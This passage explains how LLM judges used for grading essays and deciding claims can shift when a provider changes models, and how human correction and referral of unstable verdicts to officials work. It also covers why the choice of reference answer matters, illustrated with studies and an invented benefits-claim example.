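All five model changes in Sunkavalli's study shifted the average score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If a school had switched models between terms, its students' scores could have fallen sharply even though their writing had not changed. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, so a school that tracked agreement would usually have had a warning. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. One provider restricted access to a model during the study,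 so the researcher could not use it on the English essays.

Human scores on 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove. In the worst case, the correction reduced the share of wrongly failed essays from 56% to 10%. It did not remove the differences in how the models scored particular essays. Nagl objects on legal grounds that fitting a judge's weights or pass mark to human scores changes the standard itself. The examiner responsible for the standard should therefore have to approve the change.

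### Sending unstable cases to people

The agency can also use the tests to find individual cases in which the verdict depends on wording or order, and send these to an official. In another invented example, the agency runs 1,000 claims through four wordings in both orders. For each claim, it uses the majority of the eight verdicts, or the verdict from its usual prompt if they are evenly split.

| Claims that go to an official | Number | Wrong verdicts among the rest |
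|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 135 |
| Split 5–3 or 4–4 | 150 | 75 |
| Split 6–2 or closer | 250 | 50 |
| Any disagreement | 400 | 30 |

The first 150 referrals remove 60 wrong verdicts from the model's share of the work. The next 150, from the third row to the fourth, remove only 20, and the officials will get some of those wrong too. Whether the extra referrals are worthwhile depends on the cost of an official's time and the harm of a wrong verdict. A claimant who could lose a home may reasonably want a different threshold from the one the finance department prefers.

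The agency could save money by referring only the unstable claims that it would otherwise reject. This protects claimants, but it leaves every mistaken award in place, so the remaining errors tend to favour claimants.

Referral can also require much more human marking than in this example. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to mark about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human marking. Checking for stability also misses confident mistakes. In a Polish study, a model gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three draft judgments that the official examiners had given 8 to 37 points and failed for fundamental errors.

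For this reason, Nagl would also flag answers that contradict themselves, use an unexpected approach or score close to the pass mark, however confident the model is. The examiner should form a view before seeing the model's grade, to avoid being drawn towards it. That means reading the whole answer, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

### Choosing the reference answer

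Better testing can show how much harsher one model is than another, but it can't settle what the right score is, so it can't show whether either model is too harsh. In Sunkavalli's study, the human scores came from websites that mark practice essays and did not identify the markers. When the average of all the models' scores replaced the human scores as the reference, the order of the models and the 219-point gap stayed the same, and only the zero point moved.

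Enlarging the panel can reduce noise without removing a bias its members share. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Another 17 similar professors would probably have produced almost the same averages, but both groups could have shared a preference for legal jargon.

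Whoever picks the panel also influences the reference answer, because the public, officials and appeal judges may want different things. Running the model more times would give a more precise estimate of its distance from each group's answer, but would not establish which answer the agency should use. The agency should name its reference answer before the test. Otherwise it can compare the model with several answers and publish only the comparison that makes the bias look smallest.
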